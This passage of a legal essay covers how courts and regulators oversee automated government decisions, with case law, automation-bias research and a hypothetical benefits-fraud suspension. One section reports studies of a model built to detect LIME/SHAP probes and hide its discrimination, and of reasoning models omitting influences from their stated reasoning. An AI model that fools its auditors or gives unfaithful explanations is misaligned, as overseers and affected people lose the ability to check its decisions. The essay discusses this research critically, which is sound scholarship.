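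The European Commission has proposed weakening Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise between member states left out the change.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22, which prohibited most significant decisions made by a machine alone. The new rules allow most of these decisions with safeguards, although tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Under Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, an organisation must tell people about such a decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

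These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act doesn't define this phrase, but it requires anyone applying it to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and lets ministers specify what counts. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess each case before the decision takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have authority to change the outcome. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked cases have no human involvement. The draft also tells organisations to record what the reviewer did.

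Suppose a council's software gives two housing applications a low priority. Nobody looks at the first, so that applicant gets all the safeguards in Article 22C. An officer reads the second file for ten minutes and agrees with the software. The second applicant gets none of them, even if the rating tipped the balance, because, as Huq notes, the article doesn't cover decisions in which AI materially influences an official who is meaningfully involved. (The council still has its common-law duty to inquire.)

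That is defensible if the officer really weighed the file. But it gives the council a reason to call any review meaningful. An applicant whose officer only clicked "approve" is entitled to information about the decision if the officer's involvement wasn't meaningful, but she needs that information to show that it wasn't. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support". It also cites a survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they checked automated outputs but only 67% reported significant checking.

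The same Act has weaker rules for security work. Police can withhold the safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. For the intelligence services, the restrictions do not apply if a person had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if they did not use it.

### A law that names automation bias

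The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating how companies design systems for human oversight. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, which includes many tools for policing, migration and public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

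Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, shortly before they were due to start. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as policing and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe the AI Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Their paper, *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), argues that the Act misplaces the duty by requiring the system's supplier to make awareness of automation bias possible. Workload, training and working conditions also cause the bias, and the organisation using the system controls those. They also fear that suppliers will treat the duty as a requirement to print a notice, which would probably achieve as little as the reminders in Skitka's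 flight simulator.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Skitka's two-person crews did no better than individuals, but they worked side by side, so separate checks might help more. Two people comparing the same pair of lookalike photographs could still make the same mistake. EU or national lawmakers can also exempt police and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate, and those are the officials most likely to detain someone over a false match.

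### Can people do what the rules ask?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them depend on people overseeing algorithms, which people can't do reliably. Police in London, for example, thought live facial recognition matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges do override their tools, but often in ways that make decisions harsher or more racially unequal. Agencies also adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its errors, which can be harder than making the prediction.

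Green also argues that oversight rules make bad tools acceptable. A legislature that wouldn't let an algorithm decide alone may allow it if promised that a person will check the results. When something goes wrong, the person who checked takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man over a false face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. A court would repeat the legislature's mistake if it took an officer's signature as proof that the tool was good enough to use.

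This second argument is convincing, but the first is too general. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a risk score to help child-abuse hotline staff decide which reports to investigate, and a technical fault meant that some of the scores they saw were wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. The staff had other information, including what the caller had reported. The law students who reviewed default judgments in Los Angeles also caught most of their assistant's mistakes, and they could check its answers against the documents.

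In both cases, the reviewers could check the output against facts about the case, so they didn't have to be better forecasters than the machine. An official who sees only a stranger's risk score and the data that went into it has no other facts to check it against, so a court should ask what information the reviewer had that the tool lacked.

Better design could also help. Green mentions experiments in which making a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion improved the results. A written record of that first decision would also be useful in court, because it would show when an official had changed it to match the algorithm's suggestion. But Green doubts that design and training can fully solve the problem. He wants agencies to produce evidence that their planned oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt a tool.

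### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

American judges faced a similar choice about their own use of risk scores. Police linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

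The company that made COMPAS wouldn't reveal how it weighed the answers to its questionnaire. Loomis argued that this violated due process because he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate. He also objected that the scores described groups of people, not him, and that they took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's challenge to the use of risk scores at his sentencing in 2016. It said he could check the answers in the report, and that the judge would have given him the same sentence without the scores. But a defendant can confirm that the file lists the right number of arrests without learning how much each one raised his score, or whether people with that score usually reoffend.

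The court did bar judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give other reasons that support the sentence. Every presentence report with COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that the tool was not designed for sentencing, that its developer keeps the method secret, that no study had validated it on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring and updating.

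Green calls this reasoning contradictory, because the scores can't improve sentences without changing some of them, and there is no reason to show a judge scores that must not change the sentence. He slightly overstates the problem, because the court let judges use the scores for other questions, such as the conditions of probation. But the contradiction does apply to the prison term, which is the part of the sentence Loomis was challenging.

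Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They gave 878 Americans who had served on juries descriptions of defendants from 50 real cases, along with the machine's predictions. The researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence in those estimates, but not their decisions on whether to grant bail. Putting the warnings into plainer language made no real difference, and neither did telling people that the predictions were not very accurate.

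Participants followed the advice significantly less only when the researchers combined feedback, payment for correct answers and strong graphical warnings. Even then, they departed from the advice more when it was closer to the truth. The participants weren't judges, and they were deciding bail, not sentences. But the warnings failed because a general warning that a tool makes mistakes doesn't help anyone find the mistake in a particular case, and that probably applies to judges too.

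### What must an explanation contain?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on what people are entitled to learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

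The judges held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because most people couldn't understand them. The complexity of the process doesn't excuse the firm from explaining it. In a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

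If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling prevents countries from excluding such information automatically, as an Austrian law generally did. Loomis had no comparable right, and neither he nor the Wisconsin court that decided his case saw how COMPAS worked.

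If a person learns from an explanation that a longer stay at her address would have helped, she can correct a wrong move-in date. But the explanation doesn't show whether short stays predict unpaid phone bills, and she would need test results to challenge that assumption.

### When a system is too opaque to use

Dutch judges had already required more than an explanation to the person affected. Government software called AERIUS calculated how much nitrogen a farm or other project would deposit on nearby nature reserves, and officials relied on the results when granting permits. In 2017, the country's highest administrative court said that such software could become a "black box" that left objectors at a disadvantage. It required the authorities to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind AERIUS fully, in good time and without being asked. Experts could then test the model before a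 dispute arose over a particular project.

SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, combined records from many government databases and flagged people for possible investigation, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. Human investigators followed up the flags. The government refused to disclose the risk model because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life despite this follow-up, in large part because nobody outside the government, including the court, could check the government's description of how the system worked.

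In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU considered an EU law that requires airlines to hand over passenger data, which the authorities screen for signs of terrorism and serious crime using "pre-determined criteria". The court held that this wording rules out machine learning that can change its criteria, or their weights, without human review. It added that such a system might be too opaque for anyone to know why it had flagged a passenger, which could leave the passenger with no effective way to challenge the result. The court also required a person to review every match before the authorities acted on it. In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people whom the screening flagged were false matches.

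The ruling interprets one EU law and doesn't prohibit learning systems in general. A model that stops changing after training might comply with the court's wording and still be just as hard to understand. French law has a broader restriction, according to Maximilien Lanna's account in *Case 1* (2026), a collection of national answers to a hypothetical about an automated refusal of a business grant. An authority that can't explain a learning system in detail may use it only to support a human decision. A decision based on an algorithm is also void if the authority doesn't disclose that it used one.

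French law therefore relies on a human official to make up for the lack of an explanation. But the official can't explain the output any better than the applicant can, so this works only if the official has independent evidence about the case.

Austrian courts can sometimes avoid the problem. Matthias Zußner explains in the same collection that an administrative court there makes its own findings of fact and decides for itself whether the applicant should have received the grant. The judge doesn't need to understand the software. This works well for a question such as how much a restaurant earned last year, but not for a forecast of whether its owner will commit fraud, because a judge can't look up the answer.

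### Why an explanation may be wrong

CK couldn't have known from the information she received that it described a different result from the one that lost her the contract. Even an honest company can give an explanation that doesn't match the decision, because many explanations of learned models come from a second calculation run after the decision was made. A common method feeds the model many slightly altered versions of a person's data and records how the output changes. It then builds a simple approximation of how the model behaves on data similar to that person's. The explanation describes this approximation, which may be a poor match for the model.

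Someone can also exploit the difference deliberately. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) tested the two popular explanation methods named in the title. They built a model that sorted people by race, and added a component that detected the artificial inputs these methods use and classified those by a harmless factor instead. The explanations pointed to the harmless factor, although the model still discriminated against real people.

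Language models can write their own explanations, but these may omit what affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that a plausible explanation doesn't prove what caused an output.

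People also invent reasons after they decide, and a court may hold an official to a reason the official adopts, whatever its source. McMahon could use ChatGPT's rationales against the US government partly because Fox had relied on them to cancel grants. But if a court is asking why the machine produced an output, a false explanation is worse than none. A false explanation would also defeat Brennan-Marquez's reason for demanding explanations from the police, because the judge would be examining reasoning that had played no part in the suspicion.

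### What could a court check instead?

A log is the simplest alternative. If an agency saved the data it entered, the software version, the output and the time of each step, a court can reconstruct what happened without needing the software to explain its output. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could use time stamps to look for signs of inattention. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims that they rejected with the help of software. Cigna disputed the report. An average that short is strong evidence that nobody read the files, but an average of ten minutes would show only that the reviewers had time to read them.

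A court can also have somebody rerun the software with one fact changed, such as an applicant's postcode, and compare the result with the official explanation. The rerun has to use the same version of the software, and a chatbot that gives varying answers has to be run many times with each postcode. Rerunning the software doesn't show whether the postcode is a good predictor. To judge that, the court needs test results from cases with known outcomes.

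None of this shows whether officials checked the output properly, so lawyers often ask how frequently they override it. Suppose software flags 1,000 benefit claims as fraudulent in a year and officials clear 20 of them, an override rate of 2%. An independent audit of a random sample then suggests that about 300 of the flags (30%) were wrong. The table compares what the officials did with some alternatives, assuming that all 20 cleared claims were honest.

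| What officers did with the 1,000 flags | Wrong flags cleared | Correct flags cleared | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed them all | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Cleared 20 | 20 | 0 | 280 |
| Cleared 300 at random | 90 | 210 | 420 |
| Cleared 300 after careful checks | 240 | 60 | 120 |

The officers missed 280 of the 300 wrong flags, so their review was almost useless. But if the audit had found that only 2% of the flags were wrong, clearing 20 could have been a perfect result. The override rate is the same in both cases, so a court can learn little from it without knowing the tool's error rate. Even with both rates, a court can't tell why officers missed the errors. They may never have opened the files, which suggests rubber-stamping. Or they may have read the files carefully and found nothing that could reveal a mistake, which suggests that the agency gave them an impossible task. Either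 way, an officer's signature gives a court no reason to trust the flag.

A high override rate isn't reassuring by itself either. In the table, officers who cleared 300 claims at random left more mistakes than officers who confirmed everything. Green notes that European and British guidance has warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. An agency that treated this as a target could meet it by telling staff to disagree more often, with or without a reason.

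An agency could test its reviewers directly by giving them some files with deliberately wrong flags and counting how many of the errors they catch. Airports test security staff this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A benefits agency would have to use invented claimants, or remove the false flags before anyone lost money.

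## How much deference should courts give to a decision based on AI?

Even with an agency's logs, test results and override rates, a court needs a rule for deciding how much weight to give them. At least six rules are possible, and they all lead to the same answer in easy cases. A hypothetical case shows where they differ.

A state agency pays Ruth, a delivery driver with two children, $900 a month in benefits. After two large deposits reach her bank account, the agency's software gives her claim a fraud score of 93 out of 100. An official opens her file, suspends her payments two minutes later and records the score as the only reason. The file contains a letter from Ruth's sister explaining that the deposits were a loan.

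When the agency tested its software, full investigations found fraud in 800 of 1,000 claims with scores above 90. They found it in 600 of 1,000 claims that experienced officials picked using the same bank and benefit records but no software. Few people in the test had irregular earnings like Ruth's, and the software can't read letters.

### Six rules for one suspension

The simplest rule gives the software's output the same deference as a human expert's opinion. American courts already defer heavily to agencies on models and statistics, and Coglianese and Lai expect courts to treat machine learning the same way (*Assessing Automated Administration*, 2022). They point out that human decision-making can be opaque too, and that nobody expects officials to explain their decisions completely. If courts reviewed software more strictly, agencies would have a reason to keep using worse methods. Ruth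 would probably lose under this rule, because a reasonable official could rely on a score that is right 80% of the time.

But an expert earns deference by applying knowledge to the case at hand. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron argue that automation can undermine the justification for having agencies, because litigation has shown that agencies use automated systems with little expertise or flexibility. An experienced fraud investigator would have read the letter and could have told the court why it was unconvincing, but nobody at Ruth's agency did either of these things.

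A court could instead defer to an agency only as far as it finds the agency's view persuasive, as the US Supreme Court did in *Skidmore v. Swift & Co* (1944). Seven men at a packing plant sued for overtime for the several nights a week they had agreed to stay on or near the premises in case of fire. Alarms were rare, and the men could sleep or play pool. The official who enforced the wage law thought that their sleeping and eating time wasn't work but that the rest of their waiting was. The Court held that his view didn't bind judges but deserved respect, because he had more experience of such questions than a judge was likely to get from one case. Its weight would depend on how thoroughly he had considered the matter, whether his reasoning was valid, whether he had been consistent, and anything else that gave his view "power to persuade".

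Lawyers now know *Skidmore* mainly as a rule about interpreting statutes, and Zaic (2026) notes that it has become more important since the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. But the Court in *Skidmore* treated the men's working time as a question of fact, so the case is closer to Ruth's than its reputation suggests. A judge applying *Skidmore* would give the score some weight because of the test, though less for someone with irregular earnings. The official's approval would get almost no weight, because a two-minute review that left a letter unread was not thorough. The judge would probably send the case back to the agency for a new decision.

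In *Against Deferential Skidmore*, McGinnis and Pillari (2026) object that this kind of deference gives the government's view a weight that no other litigant's view would get, and that it conflicts with the Administrative Procedure Act. Their argument concerns questions of law, which judges must decide for themselves after *Loper Bright*. On questions of fact, the usual tests are already more lenient to agencies than *Skidmore*. A greater problem in Ruth's case is that the factors have no fixed weights, so a judge can find whatever they already believed persuasive. It also now takes little effort to appear thorough, because a language model can write a ten-page justification for a decision made in two minutes.

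Judges could avoid these difficulties by deciding for themselves whether Ruth committed fraud. At least one independent person would then examine the evidence. The judge could hear from Ruth and her sister and still treat the score as evidence. Ruth would win if the judge believed her sister. However, the judge might be worse than the software at spotting fraud. The hearings would also be expensive. If all 1,000 people with high scores appealed, two-hour hearings would take one judge a full working year.

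Under another approach, courts review a decision more strictly when the person has more to lose. Craig suggests something similar for England when AI threatens fundamental rights. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related argument based on who is affected. American courts generally trust legislatures, but in a footnote to a 1938 case, the Supreme Court called for closer scrutiny of laws aimed at minorities, who may be unable to protect themselves through politics. Katyal thinks people who are poorly represented in an AI system's data need similar protection. She describes a woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a contractor began using a secret algorithm. The cut made it impossible for her to stay in her family home. A court agreed that this violated due process,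 because the contractor hadn't disclosed what the algorithm considered or why it reached its result.

If Ruth needs her $900 for rent, a judge following this approach would ask why nobody had considered the letter, and would probably overturn the suspension. But high stakes are also a reason to use the most accurate method available, and they don't make officials or judges any better at detecting fraud. Small losses can also add up. If a software fault took $20 from each of 500,000 people, they would lose $10 million in total, but none of them would get strict review.

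Ruth would win most easily under a fixed rule that machine output alone never justifies a decision against someone, as the judge in *Osorio v. Kilmer* held for arrests. She wouldn't need an expert or statistics, because the official recorded nothing except the score. The rule would also be easy for officials to follow, perhaps too easy, because next time the official could write "high score and two large deposits" even though the software had already counted the deposits. A court could require independent evidence, but it would then have to find out what information the software had used. The rule also treats all tools alike, so an agency couldn't rely solely on one that was right 99.9% of the time.

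Finally, courts could defer more to a tool that the agency has shown to outperform people. This would reward agencies for testing, and deference would grow as tools improved. The agency would point out that its software was right 80% of the time and its officials only 60%. Ruth would have to show that the test didn't reliably measure the software's accuracy for people with irregular earnings, and the agency would hold most of the evidence.

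The table shows what would probably happen to Ruth's suspension under each rule, and how the result would change if one fact were different.

| Rule | The case as described | If nobody had tested the software | If the official had phoned the sister and explained why her story was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same deference as for an expert | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Weight for testing and reasoning (*Skidmore*) | Goes back to the agency | Goes back to the agency | Stands |
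| Fresh decision by the court | Depends on whether the judge believes the sister | Depends on whether the judge believes the sister | Depends on whether the judge believes the sister |
| Stricter review for higher stakes | Falls | Falls | Stands |
| Machine output alone never enough | Falls | Falls | Stands |
| More deference for better performance | Stands | Gets no extra deference | Stands |

The second column shows the worst problem with treating software like an expert. Courts seldom ask a human expert official for an error rate, so a court that treated software the same way would uphold decisions based on software that nobody had tested. The last column suggests that a phone call would have helped the agency more than any argument about deference.

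The choice of rule may matter less in practice than the table suggests. *Deference Realities* (2026), a study of American litigation against agencies since 1875, raises the possibility that rules on deference don't affect who wins. Even if they don't, a rule can still influence what agencies do before anyone sues, including whether they test their software or read letters.

### If the software is better than the official

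The argument for deferring to capable software is stronger than it may look from Ruth's position. If officials chose which 1,000 claims to suspend, 400 honest people would lose their benefits, compared with 200 if the agency used the software to choose. A court that made the agency return to its old method to preserve human judgement would therefore double the number of honest people harmed. The people who keep their benefits because the agency used the software never learn of it, and nobody represents them in court.

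Coglianese and Lai argue that a court or agency should always compare a tool with the human alternative, not with perfection. They cite research suggesting that an algorithm could reduce the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime, and that another could help environmental inspectors find up to six times as many additional polluters as they find now. They also suggest that due process might one day require the government to use algorithms. But the jail and pollution figures are estimates of what would happen if officials adopted the tools, and in the Dane County bail trial the formula did worse than the judge.

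Language models extend the argument from prediction to legal judgement. In Posner and Saran's simulated war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o usually agreed with the federal judges but followed precedent more closely. Strangely, the judges upheld a sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when precedent favoured reversing it than when precedent favoured upholding it. A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), repeated a different experiment on judges and found no invented material or logical errors in GPT's legal reasoning. Posner and Saran concluded that GPT-4o was "not ready for prime time", but it is now an old model, so their conclusion is weak evidence about current models.

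These experiments show that a model can follow the law closely. That amounts to judging well only if judges should never depart from the law. A newspaper article excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* notes that the judges' departures could show either fallibility or superior wisdom. Fraud is a simpler question, because Ruth either hid income or didn't. A court can measure how often software answers such questions correctly, and should take a high accuracy rate seriously.

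It doesn't follow that the court should defer to the software when Ruth appeals. People who appeal aren't a random sample of those with high scores. Suppose that half of the 200 honest people appeal, but only a tenth of the 800 who committed fraud. The court would hear 180 appeals, 100 of them from honest people, so the software would be right about only 44% of the people who came to court. An accuracy of 80% is a good reason for the agency to use the software to choose whom to investigate, but a poor reason for a judge to assume that it was right about Ruth. (Officials working without software would do even worse. On the same assumptions, they would be right about only 23% of the people who appealed.)

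The test also compared the software with officials who saw only the same records. It didn't measure how well officials would do if they had the software's score and the letter and could make phone calls.

Another reason for caution is that software can repeat the same error in many cases. If it mistakes irregular earnings for fraud, every office will suspect the same drivers. Coglianese and Lai reply that an agency can correct one shared system more easily than it can retrain many officials. They are probably right, but somebody has to find the fault first. A court that looks closely at Ruth's case might find a fault that affects thousands of other people, so close review is more worthwhile here than it would be for one official's mistake.

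A tool that does well in a test can also do badly in use. Coglianese and Lai give the example of an economic model that forecasts employment well in stable times but fails during a pandemic. They add that human judgement can fail in unusual circumstances too, and recommend running new software alongside officials for a while before relying on it. In Ruth's case, the agency would need to know how often the software was right about people with irregular earnings. If the test included only 20 of them and the software was wrong about 12, its overall result would still be 80%.

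Vendors often control this evidence, so Coglianese and Lai advise agencies to negotiate contracts that let them disclose test results. Courts could encourage this by giving no extra deference to software whose test results the agency can't produce. In his 2025 lecture, Sales suggested that when there are signs of a systemic problem, judges could require the public body to explain how the system works and what results it produces, because the public body has that information. Courts already do something similar when they draw conclusions against a party that fails to call an obvious witness.

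The deepest objection is that officials must justify their use of public power with reasons, however accurate their decisions are. Sales notes that models usually predict people's behaviour from the past, and so don't account for people's capacity to change. He also thinks that people benefit from being heard by another human being. Supporters of automation can reply that a general description of how the software works should be enough. That reply is convincing when an agency is only choosing whose claim to investigate, but much weaker when it stops someone's payments, because a person in Ruth's position can't answer a general description. If the agency had told Ruth that it thought the deposits were income, she could have pointed to the letter. Giving reasons therefore also makes decisions more accurate, at least when the person has information that the software lacks.

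The best rule is probably a combination. A court can follow *Skidmore* and give weight to a score that has tested well, but only for the kinds of people and decisions the test covered. Before a serious loss such as Ruth's, it can also require someone to consider the evidence the software couldn't use. If nobody did, the judge has no human judgement to defer to, and can send the case back or decide it afresh. The agency could still use the software to choose whom to investigate, which is where the software has the greatest advantage over officials.

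### Who can help the judge?

A judge needs no technical knowledge to see that nobody read a letter, but deciding whether a test was sound is harder. Sales points out that the UK Supreme Court has said that courts are poorly equipped for statistical inquiries into whether a government system is unfair.

Judges can appoint their own expert, independent of both sides. An expert who charged $400 an hour for 50 hours would cost $20,000, nearly two years of Ruth's benefits. If each side hired its own expert, the cost would at least double, and Sales warns that cross-examining them would be slow and alien to English judicial review. In an earlier lecture, *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, Sales (2024) suggested that courts could try directing the parties to agree on a statement of how the system works. He also wants courts to group cases about the same system. If 200 honest claimants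 shared the cost of a $20,000 report, each would pay $100. But a mistake in that report would affect all of them, and the judge might accept it as readily as the official accepted the score.

AI could make some of this help much cheaper. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a federal appeals judge who consulted a model on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". A judge could similarly ask a model what is missing from an agency's test report. An article on Lawfare describes using a model to answer questions from a real appeal about TikTok. On one question, the model's first answer included arguments that the government's lawyer had reached only after a judge pressed him. But the experiment also exposed weaknesses, including in how the model handled a question containing a made-up legal ruling. A judge can safely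 use a model to find questions for an expert, but relying on its assessment of the software would mean trusting one automated system to evaluate another.

Sales, in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021), proposes a permanent expert commission of programmers, supported by lawyers and ethicists. The commission would examine important systems before and after public bodies started using them, see secret code in confidence and publish as much as it could. A court could refer a technical question to the commission, and the commission could refer a human rights question to a court. Sales gave an early version of this argument in a 2019 London lecture, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law*.

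Sales wrote that the commission "will not be cheap", but he thought the cost proportionate to the risk. Calo and Citron support his view of the cost, because thorough checks on software are expensive at first but benefit everyone whose case the software later handles. The commission would have to compete with technology companies for staff, and might come to see systems the way the companies do. Sales acknowledged the danger of one expert elite monitoring another, and the only remedy he suggested was openness. In his 2024 and 2025 lectures, he mentions the commission only in a footnote.

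Those lectures concentrate on what judges could do without new institutions. Sales suggests judges could review a system more strictly the more opaque it is, require public bodies to disclose how it works before a case begins, and allow claimants more than the usual three months to sue. In 2024 he also suggested that if a public body can't explain how its system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and order a human official to make it again. His 2025 lecture leaves this out. The presumption would help Ruth because she wouldn't need an expert. If officials spent 20 minutes on each new decision, redoing 1,000 suspensions would take one official about two months. A bigger drawback is that an agency might have to give up software that was accurate but hard to explain. Sales hopes to avoid that kind of waste, and wants courts to give public bodies time to repair a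 system that generally works well. In the meantime, a judge could forbid the agency to suspend anyone based on a score alone.

A government could also require certification before an agency uses any high-stakes tool. Certification can stop a bad tool before it harms anyone, which courts can rarely do. But the agency would have to pay for testing and wait for the results, and small vendors might be unable to afford the testing. If every update required a new certificate, an agency that found a fault might have to keep using the faulty version for months.

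Certification could easily bring back blind deference. Suppose that Ruth's agency had a certificate stating that its software was 80% accurate. The official would trust the certificate, and the judge would trust the official for relying on it. But the certifying body might have relied on the vendor's own tests, and nobody would have asked about delivery drivers. This risk is realistic because *Florida v. Harris* already allows a presumption in favour of certified drug dogs. A similar presumption for software would be more dangerous, since an update can change every copy overnight.

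To reduce the risk, a certificate should name the version, the minimum score, the purpose and the groups of people in the test, and it should expire when any of these changes. The agency should also have to report errors it finds while using the system. A judge could then accept the certificate as evidence of what the body had tested, and still ask whether the test was relevant to Ruth's case.
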